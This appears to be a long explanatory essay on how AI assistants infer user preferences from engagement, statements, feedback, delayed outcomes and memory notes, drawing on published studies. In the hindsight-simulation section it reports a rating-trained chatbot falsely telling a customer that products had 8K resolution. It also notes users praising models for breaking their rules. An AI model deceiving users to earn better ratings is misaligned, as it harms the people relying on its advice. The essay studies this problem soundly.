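Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that what a user does can differ from what she wants, even when she acts freely and sees every option. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

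In their model, a person who browses a feed has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and on average wants $1/(1-q)$ items. After each item there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next, even if the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". Let $v$ be the average value of an item that the reflective self still wants, and $W$ the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time. The expected number of items, $T$, and the expected net benefit, $S$, are then

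$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{p\,W}{1-p}$$

Suppose that $v$ is 3, $W$ is 1 and the person wants five items. Without any moreishness, she looks at five and gains 10. If the platform makes its feed moreish enough that she looks at ten, the five extra items reduce her gain to 5. If the platform instead makes the feed so satisfying that she wants ten items, she gains 20. The platform observes a session of ten items in both of the last two cases. If it keeps raising the moreishness, her sessions lengthen until the loss from the extra items exceeds the gain from the items she wanted, and then she stops opening the app.

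Engagement can also mislead when users have self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This is probably the more common case for assistants, since a twelve-message conversation can mean that the user was interested or that the first answer left out what she needed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Help with a printing quote may come close to meeting the first condition, but a chatbot that people use for company may not.

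In this model, the decision to come back is better evidence than the length of a visit because the reflective self makes it. But a user may also come back out of habit, because her employer pays for the assistant, or because the previous answer didn't work. The first message of the new conversation often shows why the user returned. For example, "the printer rejected the file" suggests that the previous answer didn't work, and "now for the next chapter" suggests that it did.

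The argument depends on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that what a person wants on reflection is what she really wants. Someone who regrets an evening of videos the next morning may be right, or may be undervaluing the rest she got from it. The model also shows only what could happen, and doesn't measure how much any real feed makes people want to keep watching.

### Whether statements are more reliable

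Kleinberg and colleagues recommend surveying users about what they want, but as a check on engagement data rather than a replacement, because surveys produce far less data and may be noisy. For example, a platform could test whether users report more satisfaction after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.

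What people ask for differs from what engagement would give them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults curated for themselves with a feed that maximized engagement. The curated feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than randomly generated feeds did. This is evidence that stated preferences aren't just unreliable, because choices that were pure noise should have produced about as much overlap as the random feeds. The participants were to some extent avoiding what the engagement ranking favored. They weren't simply choosing to hear from their own side, since their feeds contained about as much news from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed. The result doesn't establish that they would have been happier with their own selection after a month of using it.

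A second study, *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), did ask people which feed they preferred, and found that the answer depended on how they had been asked what they wanted. Participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time, but still preferred the baseline 29% of the time. Participants who filled in structured settings by hand were split almost evenly, with 33% for their own feed and 28% for the baseline. Stated preferences can therefore be a poor guide to what a user wants because the form had no place for what the user meant.

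Statements and behavior may be most useful together. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared free-text descriptions of what users like with records of their interactions. The text gave much better predictions for users with little history and remained competitive as the history grew. Combining the two gave the best predictions. When a language model reduced the text to a compact table of features, the table kept most of the text's predictive value, which is encouraging for assistants that store short notes.

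*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) finds that a user's reviews of particular items are more useful for predicting their next rating than general descriptions of their taste. Language models wrote those descriptions by summarizing the reviews, so this isn't a fair test of what people write about themselves. It is close to what an assistant does when it saves notes about a user, though, and it suggests that the occasions behind a note such as *Ana prefers short answers* would predict better than the note itself.

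### Rephrased requests, corrections and thanks

Assistants get most of their feedback from what the user types next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every message after the first in 109 real conversations. Users rephrased requests, pointed out errors with or without a correction, asked for missing information, and occasionally gave praise. Late in long conversations, more than half of their messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

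A rephrased request can mean that the assistant misunderstood, that the first wording was poor, or that the user changed her mind. Comparing the two wordings helps tell these apart. If Ana adds that the catalogue is for a museum, she had probably left out something the assistant needed. If she repeats a condition from her first request, the assistant probably missed it. Radlinski and Joachims used rephrased searches similarly. They assumed that the user wanted the same thing throughout, and counted a result she clicked after the second query as better than those she had skipped after the first.

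A user who thanks an assistant may be satisfied, being polite or ending the conversation. Liu and colleagues found another reason in one of their two collections of conversations, which came from a website where people compare models. Many of the requests that led to praise there were attempts to make a model break its rules, and the users were praising it for doing so. Training a model to earn such thanks would have rewarded it for breaking its rules. Thanks for something specific, such as a point about image rights that solved a problem, is better evidence that the answer helped than thanks alone.

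Software also has to detect the feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Current models would probably do much better. But some of the ambiguity is in the messages themselves, since the researchers reached only moderate agreement on the type of feedback (0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

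Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticized, either with or without seeing the criticism, and trained smaller models on the results. With data from everyday conversations, seeing the criticism raised one model's score on short test questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. On longer and more complex requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the model's 26.0 before any training. A second model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the longer requests were already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows explicit instructions less closely. They were trying to improve a model for everybody, so the result applies only indirectly to a note about one person, but such a note could cause the same problem. An inferred preference is most useful when the request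 leaves something open, and it can do harm when the user has already said what she wants.

A user's next message can provide very effective feedback under the right conditions. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes to a model, which had to pick the right ones out of ten. After each round of games, a copy of the original model classified the players' reactions as positive or negative, and the researchers used these labels to retrain the model that played. Over six rounds, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82%, without anyone rating its moves. The copy could interpret reactions like "not again" even though it was bad at the game.

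The game probably worked so well because each round had one correct selection and players could see at once what the model had chosen. In that setting, "No, the other one" has few explanations besides a wrong selection. Users don't complain about errors they can't see, so the method would have learned nothing from the missing notice period. Even in the game, Chen and colleagues had to leave out the last move each time because no message followed it.

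### The same question two years apart

Even a direct answer to a direct question, which seems the clearest kind of signal, may not reflect anything lasting about a user. *Test-retest reliability* measures how stable such answers are by correlating the answers that the same people give on two occasions. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) uses this measure to audit financial advice from language models.

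The main data came from a US survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 to choose one of four answers describing how much financial risk they were willing to take. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. The financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had surely changed their minds, but the average answer hardly moved. In a separate study without a crisis, 171 people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Six months later, 36% changed their rating by two points or more, and the correlation was 0.57.

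The researchers then described 800 of the American households to seven models and asked what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. Each household appeared once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and everything else stayed the same. The table gives the average change in the recommended share, in percentage points. The last column gives the change when the models received the same prompt twice.

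| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Ticking a different box could shift the recommendation by a quarter to a third of a person's savings. The effect was largest for younger people. Averaged over the models, the change was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over, partly because younger people changed their answers more often and the models limit how much stock they recommend to older clients. A human adviser who relied as heavily on one answer would show the same swings. Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that the models are worse than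 people.

Some movement is right, since the answer does carry information. A standard method from psychological testing gives an estimate of how much. Let $x$ be the client's answer and $m$ the answer that her age, income and other facts would predict. The best estimate of her lasting attitude is

$$\hat{t} = m + \lambda(x - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of the answer and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. In the American data $\rho$ was 0.47 and $R^2$ was 0.21, so $\lambda$ is 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33.

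Suppose the facts about a client predict a 2 on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If she answers 3 one year, her estimated risk attitude is 2 + 0.33 × 1 = 2.33. If she answers 2 the next time, the estimate falls to 2. An adviser that recommends 27 points more in stocks for each level would change its recommendation by 27 points if it took her answers literally, but by only 9 if it discounted them this way.

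By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have. That ratio is less certain than the changes in advice, because calculating it means treating every change over two years as noise and assuming that each model's behavior when told the answers are very reliable reflects its judgment of how much attitude should count. With the reliability from the six-month study, the ratio falls to between 1.8 and 2.4. With a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have moved its advice by about the right amount, and the other models would still have moved theirs too much.

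### Warning the model, or asking the client

Bakshi and colleagues first tried adding a warning that about four in ten people later choose a different answer. The warning cut the average change in advice by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models. But the models moved everyone toward a middling portfolio instead of discounting each client's answer toward what that client's circumstances would predict. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk at all got a recommendation of 22% stocks on average, up from 4%.

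More questions could help in principle. Three equally reliable questions with independent errors would have a combined reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for one. Ana's five requests in one week wouldn't have independent errors, because they shared a cause. When the researchers added three questions about particular investments, the advice became more cautious but, for most models, not detectably steadier relative to the differences between clients. Those questions didn't measure the same attitude repeatedly, so adding them didn't really test whether repeated measurement helps.

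A single clarifying question worked much better than the warning. In a test with 200 households, the models saw each client's earlier answer and a new answer that differed by one level. When the models gave advice immediately, they changed their recommendation by 33.5 points on average. The change fell to 1.9 points when the adviser first asked about the difference and the client replied, from a script, that she had picked the wrong statement. If she replied that the change was deliberate, the models changed their recommendation slightly more than when they hadn't asked. The warning had reduced the change only to 17.8 points, and had also removed about half of the response to a change that the client confirmed.

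This is a best case because the scripted replies were perfectly clear and the researchers supplied the question. A real assistant would first have to notice the discrepancy and decide whether it was worth interrupting the client. A real client may also not know why she answered differently. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as the exchange, so the information accounted for most of the benefit.

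Bakshi and colleagues also argue that deciding what to do with an unreliable answer takes more than statistics. A client's age and wealth affect how much risk she can afford, but how much she is willing to take is up to her. Moving a cautious client from 4% to 22% stocks corrects an error if her answer was noise, but overrides her if she meant it. It's impossible to tell which from one answer, so they prefer remedies that gather more information from the client.

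Likewise, the assistant had no reason to discount Ana's requests when it answered them in March, but it should discount them when making its prediction about July.

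## Learning when feedback arrives late

Ana's silence between July and November didn't show that the assistant's answer about the lease was good, because the consequences of a bad answer might not have reached her yet. Silence doesn't show that advice failed, either. If the assistant helps her apply for a grant and she hasn't mentioned winning it two weeks later, the jury may not have met.

Online advertisers may not learn right away whether an ad led to a sale. A *conversion* is the action an advertiser wants someone to take after clicking an ad, such as making a purchase. Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* warns that recent ads may look weaker than older ones because some customers who clicked haven't bought yet. Depending on the advertiser's settings, a conversion can appear in the reports up to 90 days after the click.

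### Whether a success will come, and when

In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) proposed separately estimating whether a click will ever lead to a conversion and how long the conversion will take if it does. The software treats a missing conversion as a failure only after the predicted delay has passed, because before then the conversion may still come.

A short calculation turns this into a probability. Let $p$ be the probability that a success ever comes, and let $S(t)$ be the share of eventual successes that take longer than $t$. At time $t$, the success has already arrived with probability $p(1-S(t))$, is still on its way with probability $pS(t)$, or will never come, with probability $1-p$. If nothing has arrived, only the last two remain possible, and they add up to $1-p+pS(t)$. The probability that success is still coming is therefore

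$$\frac{p\,S(t)}{1-p+p\,S(t)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again. The probability of seeing no result by time $t$ is $S(t)$ if a success is coming and 1 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is $S(t)$.

Suppose that 40% of clicks lead to a purchase and that the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 days, so $S(t) = e^{-t/10}$. After 5 days without a purchase, $S$ is 0.61 and the probability that one is still coming has fallen only from 0.40 to 0.243/0.843, or 0.29. After 30 days, $S$ is 0.05 and the probability is 0.03.

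The formula also works for complaints. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a three-sentence answer about a lease leaves out something that will cost Ana money, and that such problems take an average of 120 days to appear. After a week without a complaint, the chance is still 19%. If only one in ten people who discover such a problem would ever tell the assistant, $S(t)$ never falls below 0.9, so even permanent silence lowers the chance only to 18%. An assistant that counts every quiet week as approval would become far too confident.

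### Estimating the delay from incomplete records

The software has to estimate $p$ and $S(t)$ from records in which many outcomes are still missing. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (Wang, Carrion and colleagues, 2022) describes how the retailer JD.com does this when it compares ads. Failures never appear in the data, so a customer who will buy tomorrow looks the same today as one who will never buy.

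Dividing purchases so far by clicks so far therefore gives a rate that is too low. With the figures above, 100 clicks will eventually produce 40 purchases, but only about 16 will have arrived after five days. If the delay distribution is known, we can correct for this by dividing the 16 purchases by 0.39, the share of eventual purchases expected within five days, which gives about 40. Without this correction, a comparison of two ads can favor the one whose customers buy sooner, even if the other leads to more purchases.

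But estimating the delays requires an estimate of how many silent customers will eventually buy, which is what the software was meant to calculate. Wang and colleagues get around this by starting with a guess at both quantities. They use the formula to give each silent click a probability of converting later, re-estimate both quantities with those probabilities, and repeat these two steps until the estimates settle.

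The result can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of delays. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, change over time, often fit no standard distribution and have a long tail, with a few conversions coming very late. Suppose the average delay is still 10 days, but $S(t)$ is $1/(1+t/10)^2$, which eventually falls more slowly than the exponential. After 30 days the probability that success is still coming is 0.04, close to the earlier 0.03. After 120 days it is about 1 in 250, compared with 1 in 240,000 for the exponential version. Ana's bad news took about four months, so an assistant that assumed too short a tail would have stopped waiting for feedback well before it came.

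A success can also be undone. According to *Display advertising* (2017), Chapelle's model assumes, among other things, that the chance of a conversion stays fixed over time and that a converted click stays converted. The second assumption fails for Ana's satisfaction in July and for the book that Google's user bought and returned the next day. Advertising researchers are still extending the model. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with delays that follow one another, and *TWICE* (2026) deals with conversions that take especially long.

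### Which of forty conversations helped

When an outcome arrives, the assistant has to work out how much each earlier action contributed to it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose Ana's exhibition catalogue sells out in June and she tells the assistant, after forty conversations with it about the project. Its advice about paper stock may have saved the budget. Its advice about image rights may have been wrong until a lawyer corrected it, and the other conversations may have made no difference.

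The simplest method counts the success as evidence for everything that came before it, and it fails badly. Suppose the sell-out is 1.1 times as likely if Ana works best with short answers than if she doesn't. Counting the sell-out once raises the probability that she does from 0.50 to 0.52. If the software counts it once for each of the 40 conversations, the likelihood ratio becomes 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, and the probability rises to 0.98. This is the same double counting that made five requests in one hurried week look like strong evidence.

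*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents with a rule against this. When a task ends, each item in memory gets at most one verdict, however many steps it was involved in, so Ana's catalogue would provide one piece of evidence instead of forty. A success counts in the item's favor, while a failure counts against it only if the agent was caught in a loop. Other failures are inconclusive. The system rejects an item only after at least two negative verdicts, and only if they outnumber the positive ones. But a positive verdict shows only that the item was in use when the task succeeded. A note such as *Ana prefers short answers*, which the software would load in nearly every conversation, could receive positive verdicts for successes it had nothing to do with.

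Training a model on whole conversations raises the same difficulty. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) starts from a common method in which an agent attempts one task several times with a simulated user and gets a reward $R_k$ of 1 or 0 at the end of attempt $k$. The method gives every step in that attempt the credit

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the spread of the rewards across attempts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If half the attempts succeed, every step of a successful attempt gets a credit of about 1, including any mistake that the agent later repaired. The proposed improvement adds credit based on how the user reacts to each turn, so that a good question and a blunder no longer count alike.

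The formula also shows why one person's history is hard to learn from. Ana published one catalogue, so there is only one attempt. Its reward equals the average, so the credit for every step is zero. To know whether the advice about paper mattered, the assistant would need to know how the catalogue would have sold without that advice.

Researchers can estimate the effect of personalization by comparing people who receive it with people who don't. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, 992 participants asked language models for advice every day for five days. One group used a model that remembered their earlier conversations, another used a model that had their answers to a survey, and a third used a model without personalization. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated exposure to the model, not personalization. Without the third group, those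 changes would have seemed to come from memory.

For a single user such as Ana, the best substitute may be what she says about the outcome. A message like "The printer took the file first time with your bleed settings" links the outcome to one of forty conversations, whereas "the catalogue sold out" doesn't link it to any. Asking Ana what helped could prompt a more specific answer, although she may not remember who suggested what.

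### Early signs of a late outcome

Waiting for the real outcome is slow, so companies often use a *proxy*, an earlier signal that they expect to correlate with it. The audio service Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later. It would have to wait two months to find out whether a new show is one of them.

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, counted the days on which a user listened to a show in the 59 days after discovering it. They had 8.77 million such records, covering 200 shows for fitting their model and 200 later ones for testing it. They averaged the count over each show's listeners, and the median show had an average of 3.4 days. Each record is a row $z$ of 59 ones and zeros, one for each day, and the model treats it as

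$$\bar z \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad z = \bar z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, V)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the show's average listening pattern. $\Sigma$ describes how the early and late days of that pattern correlate across shows, and $V$ describes how individual listeners differ from it. Because the model learned both $\Sigma$ and $V$ from older shows, it can start to predict a new show's total on the first day and revise the prediction daily. Assuming an unlimited number of listeners per show, the first eight days accounted for half of the variation between shows, and the first month for 95%.

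The researchers then simulated 180 days of recommendations with the test shows. They used a *bandit*, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it picks. For each recommendation, theirs drew a random value from its current belief about every show and chose the show with the highest draw, so it kept trying shows it was unsure about. They compared four versions:

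| What the program learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Each day's listening as it came in | Close to the version with instant results |
| The full total, after 60 days | Poor choices for the first two months |
| Only whether the user came back the next day | Good for about a month, then no further improvement |
| The full total at once (impossible in practice) | Best |

The third version shows how a proxy can mislead. Returning the next day is related to forming a habit, but some shows are better at bringing listeners back the next day than at forming habits. For example, most listeners to a five-part daily serial return the next day but finish within the week. A weekly interview show gets few next-day returns, but a loyal listener plays it eight or nine times in two months. A program that uses only next-day returns picks the serial, and more data reinforces the wrong choice. In the simulation,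 this version quickly settled on a small set of inferior shows.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper with the same main title, reports a two-month test of daily updating at Spotify that involved hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group got recommendations from a system that learned about a show only from discoveries at least 60 days old. For recently released shows, daily updating produced over 50% more long-term listening per recommendation shown. Across all shows, it produced 7% more days of listening but slightly fewer discoveries, so a team that looked only at discoveries might have rejected daily updating. Listening is also only a proxy for benefit, as the potato chip example in the previous section suggests.

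Proxies work better for some outcomes than for others. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the experience of people who run such tests in industry, cites an analysis at Netflix in which short-run versions of a long-term measure led to much the same conclusions as the measure itself. The participants expected such proxies to do poorly for new products, for radical changes to existing ones, and for rare, one-time events such as travel bookings. Signing a lease is also a rare, one-time event, and nothing Ana did in the week after the July conversation resembles a small version of moving out.

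A proxy can correlate with the long-term outcome and still lead a company to the wrong decision, so *PROXIMA* (2026) also scores how often the two move in the same direction. For assistants, a promising proxy may be whether users come back to an answer they kept. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) used return visits to saved items as a proxy on a recommendation platform and improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. If Ana had reopened the July conversation while packing in November, that would have suggested the lease had become relevant again, but it wouldn't have shown whether the answer was good.

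### What delay costs a learner

Theorists measure the cost of learning as *regret*, the average shortfall from what the best option would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the regret of their program when nothing useful arrives before the final outcome. If it makes $m$ recommendations a day for $T$ days and each outcome takes $d$ days, the average regret is, apart from a small rounding term, at most

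$$\frac{d}{T}\,s\sqrt{2\ln n} \;+\; 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2n\ln n}{Tm}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $s$ is how much their true quality varies, and $\sigma$ is how much individual outcomes vary around that quality. The second term is the loss due to noisy results. Having a hundred times as many users cuts it to a tenth. The first term is the loss due to delay. It doesn't depend on $m$, and only more time or earlier information reduces it. With a 60-day wait, $d/T$ is 1/2 over four months and 1/6 over a year, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion.

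Zhang and colleagues measure the value of early signals by how much they reduce uncertainty about the final outcome, beyond what completed outcomes already reveal. If that reduction is $v$ in natural-log units, their upper limit on regret for a given day is multiplied by $e^{-v}$, so a reduction of 0.7 roughly halves it. A signal that predicts the outcome perfectly lets the program learn as if there were no delay, while an unrelated signal doesn't help. Because this is an upper limit, the actual regret can be smaller.

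McDonald and colleagues point out that a program with some randomness in its choices copes better with delay than a deterministic one, which tries something else only when its beliefs change. An assistant that always answers Ana briefly while it waits for feedback on brevity would collect forty more outcomes for short answers and none for long ones.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

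Companies commonly train assistants on ratings that people give right after a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These ratings are partly predictions. Someone who has just received advice about a television doesn't know yet whether the television will suit her, and her expectation depends on what the assistant told her. Training can therefore reward an assistant for making users optimistic.

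In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. The researchers scored the *true utility* of the result as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. As they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings from another language model playing the customer, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. In one case, the trained chatbot told the customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did.

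Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) instead delays the rating until after a simulated outcome. A language model simulates what happens after the purchase, such as the buyer finding that the television lacks the feature, and the evaluator then rates the advice. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to raise false hopes.

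The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
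| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Customers gave the two chatbots nearly the same ratings before they knew how their purchases had turned out. A company that collected only these first ratings would have had no sign that one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The first ratings had no detectable relationship with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but customers who gave the other chatbot higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases.

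The shop is a favorable case for hindsight because the researchers assigned each participant a requirement, so they knew what the person wanted and could judge the purchase's success by one fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. The simulation also has to include the consequence that matters. A model would learn to mention notice periods if the simulated tenant moved out early, but if the simulation ended when she got the keys, the three-sentence answer would be rated a success. The method improves a model for everyone but wouldn't correct Ana's note.

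*Position* (2026) argues for optimizing language models for well-being and calls for companies to offer at least one optional mode that rewards later results, such as less regret and steady progress toward a user's goals. This would address the incentive that Liang and colleagues found, but someone would have to collect those results months later from users who agree to be asked.

### Pooled data and a single person

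Nearly all of these methods depend on having many users. Advertisers estimate delays from large numbers of clicks, and the median show in the Spotify data had 5,800 listening records. Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 simulated comparisons. Ana may sign two leases in ten years, so an assistant learning from her leases alone would have very few examples.

The Spotify model would lose much of its advantage without data from many listeners. It assumes that users who get the same recommendation are interchangeable, so that the first listeners' behavior predicts that of later ones. It learns quickly because it starts with data from older shows on how early listening relates to later listening. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this prior information with an uninformative prior in a simulation, the program did about as badly as the one that waited 60 days. The version on Spotify's app adapts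 its predictions to each listener's tastes, but it uses other listeners' data to learn how tastes affect listening.

An average over many people can also be wrong for some of them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used a health coach's records to estimate what would happen if the coach always used its software tools. This looked better overall than never using them, but it looked worse for one of the two groups with low health literacy, both in satisfaction and on the objective measure. The margins of error were wide, but the average alone would have given no reason to look for such a group.

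Data pooled across users is still a good starting point. Suppose that 40% of users needed a long answer to a legal question, and that users are similar enough for this average to count as much as ten of Ana's own outcomes. If Ana then asks two legal questions and needs a long answer both times, the estimate for her becomes (4 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 50%. When users differ more, the average should count for fewer outcomes, so Ana's own outcomes outweigh it sooner.

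What an assistant learns about feedback delays may transfer between people better than what it learns about preferences. Problems with a notice period, for example, surface when tenants leave, whether they prefer short or long answers. But assistants have little evidence about these delays. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found almost no published work even on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users, or how long the effect lasts. An assistant with figures on typical delays could keep its July answer marked as unresolved and revisit it when Ana first mentions moving out.

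## When assistants record guesses as facts

Later evidence can correct a guess about a user, but if an assistant records the guess as a fact, the note doesn't show that the question is still open. *Over-inference* means asserting something about a user that the available evidence does not support, whether in a stored note or in an answer.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, sort claims about a user into four kinds. An invented user, Alex Chen, has told an assistant three things: Alex is a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and loved it, and has a cat named Pixel that knocked over a coffee. A *grounded* claim restates what Alex said, such as that Alex enjoys rock climbing. A *reasonable* claim goes one common-sense step further, such as that Alex lives in or near Seattle. A *stereotype* relies on an association about a group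 instead of evidence about Alex, such as that Alex has a modern, functional apartment because software engineers supposedly like them. A *fabricated* claim has no basis, such as that Alex is looking for a partner who shares a passion for adventure. Stereotypes and fabrications count as over-inference even if they are true, because the assistant had no way of knowing.

By these rules, *Ana asked for short answers* is grounded, and *Ana prefers short answers* would probably pass as reasonable, since it is one inference away from her five requests. So the note that led to a poor answer about her lease might not count as over-inference. The categories test whether a claim has some support, but the problem with Ana's note was weak support.

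### What ChatGPT saved

Dash and colleagues collected 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved for 65 of the 80 people who had requested their data under European law and donated it. To find out how many memories ChatGPT had saved unasked, the researchers searched the user's message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found a request for only 4%, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% unasked. The search could have missed requests in unusual wording, but probably not enough to change the result much.

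The researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it labeled 52% as containing psychological insights. These were often less intrusive than the label suggests, because the category includes any preference, wish or goal, and nearly three quarters of the psychological entries contained one. More worryingly, 7% of all entries contained data that European law specially protects, most often about health. OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

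Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what the user had said. The figure is actually the average share of words in an entry that also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy. If a user wrote "My sister is allergic to nuts" and the software saved "User is allergic to nuts", four of the five words would match. Including earlier memories also means that one inaccurate entry can count as support for the next. When the researchers compared entries only with the message that had triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%.

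In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well each of ChatGPT's entries followed from the user's history. It judged 77% to be stated or paraphrased, 14% logically inferred, 5% weakly supported and 4% unsupported. Some of the low ratings were too low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o couldn't see.

ChatGPT saved one of the weakly supported entries, "User likes Nirvana," after a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana." That is a good guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. As with Ana's note, recording the request itself (*asked for bands like Nirvana*) would have avoided the guess.

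These entries come from ChatGPT's older saved memories, so the percentages may no longer apply now that OpenAI relies on dreaming, a background process that synthesizes many chats. The newer process could distinguish a single question about Nirvana from questions about jazz every other week, but it could also combine several weak guesses into one confident description.

Software can also get a note wrong when the user has been clear. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems separately on extracting notes, updating them and answering questions. Errors arose and accumulated in the first two stages, then carried over into the answers. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her old dislike of them, but the system saves that she dislikes parrots. In another, the assistant calls a user's friend Mark by mistake. The user corrects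 the name to Joseph, but the system saves Mark anyway.

### Twelve models and three facts

Sun and colleagues made MirageBench to test how far models go beyond the evidence when they write something personal for a user. Each of its 150 invented people has 15 attributes, but the model receives only three, as facts the person has mentioned. The model then does six tasks: it writes a dating profile, plans a weekend itinerary, writes a letter of recommendation, chooses a $100 birthday gift, describes the person's home, and guesses what stresses them most.

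Twelve models did all six tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and labelled each one. A human annotator who labelled 400 of the claims, without seeing the judge's labels, agreed with it about over-inference 95% of the time. The main measure is

$$\text{over-inference rate} = \frac{\text{stereotypes} + \text{fabrications}}{\text{all claims about the user}}$$

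The table gives each kind of claim as a percentage of the model's total. The last column is the over-inference rate the model reported when it checked its own responses.

| Model | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference (judge) | Over-inference (own report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
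| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
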